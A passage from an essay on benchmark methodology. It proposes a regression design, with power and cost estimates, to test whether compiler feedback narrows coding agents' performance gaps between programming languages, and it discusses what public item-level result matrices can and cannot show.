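4. The scaffold logs every build, type check and test run, so that researchers can see whether agents asked for the feedback.
5. Each combination runs at least three times.
6. A regression estimates the separate effects.

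*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) already used part of this design to test instruction files for agents. Two agents attempted each task under three conditions, with three repeats of each. The researchers also tried out 84 candidate tasks with Codex to find some that it solved only sometimes, because a task that an agent always or never solves cannot reveal an effect. The tasks they found may have been less suited to Claude.

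The regression could extend the formula used by Ge and colleagues:

log-odds of success = model + language + feedback + (model × language) + (model × feedback) + (language × feedback) − task difficulty

The model × language term shows whether one model is unusually weak in a language compared with the other models. The language × feedback term shows whether feedback helps more in one language, though researchers should convert it into percentage points to see how far the gap between languages narrows. All versions of a task share a difficulty term, and each version also has its own term in case its translation is harder.

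Translation could still bias the comparison. If the Rust versions were all slightly harder than the Python originals, the language term would include that difference. Translating half the tasks in each direction would reduce this bias.

Companies seldom publish how much code in each language their models were trained on, so the regression would not measure training exposure directly. Comparing Rust with a rarely used language that also has a strict compiler, such as Idris, would give a rough idea of how much exposure affects scores.

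The study would have to be large. SWE-agent's repeated runs disagreed on about 12% of tasks, so the difference between a run with feedback and one without has a variance of about 0.12 from chance alone. Comparing that difference between two languages doubles the variance to 0.24. To have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point effect in the invented example, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about

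0.24 × (2.8 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 1,180

sets of four runs. That is about 400 tasks with three repeats, or 4,800 runs per model for two languages. If feedback helped much more on some tasks than on others, the study would need more tasks, not just more repeats.

Ge and colleagues put the average cost of a full run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, or $0.70 to $1 per task. At that price, 4,800 single-task runs would cost between $3,400 and $4,800 per model. LoLBench's larger tasks cost about $15 each with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, so 4,800 runs on tasks of that size would cost more than $70,000.

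### What public results for each task can settle

Existing results may answer some questions without new runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* collects 92.1 million results for individual questions and tasks from 270 benchmarks. Its table for *Multi-SWE-bench*, called a response matrix, shows whether each of 82 agents resolved each of 2,078 tasks, with results for 33% of the agent-task pairs.

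*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that nobody can assess whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to without item-level data, meaning each model's result on each task. With this data, researchers can compare two agents on exactly the same tasks, or check whether most of an agent's failures come from a single project. They can also test whether one model's score drops more than another's from Python to Go, since both attempted the same tasks.

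The matrix cannot show whether models in general are worse at Go. Each task exists in only one language, so if every agent scores poorly on the Go tasks, the tasks may be hard or the agents may all be weak in Go.

The scaffolds also change with the language. In the sample tasks Stanford displays, the Python results come from SWE-agent, OpenHands and Agentless, while those for other languages come mostly from ports of those scaffolds. This also makes the overall ranking misleading. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first with 57%, probably because that entry covers only Python tasks.

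Public results can also contain errors. Bulut found that in two of the 41 SWE-bench runs with a reported score, the task files contradicted that score. Including those two runs would have raised the estimated variance between particular pairs of models and scaffolds from 0.29 to 1.67.

The matrix also has no record of the agents' steps, so readers can't tell from it whether an agent that failed a Rust task ever ran `cargo check`. The SWE-bench team publishes such records for runs on its own leaderboards. Where those records cover languages other than Python, researchers could use them to count build commands.
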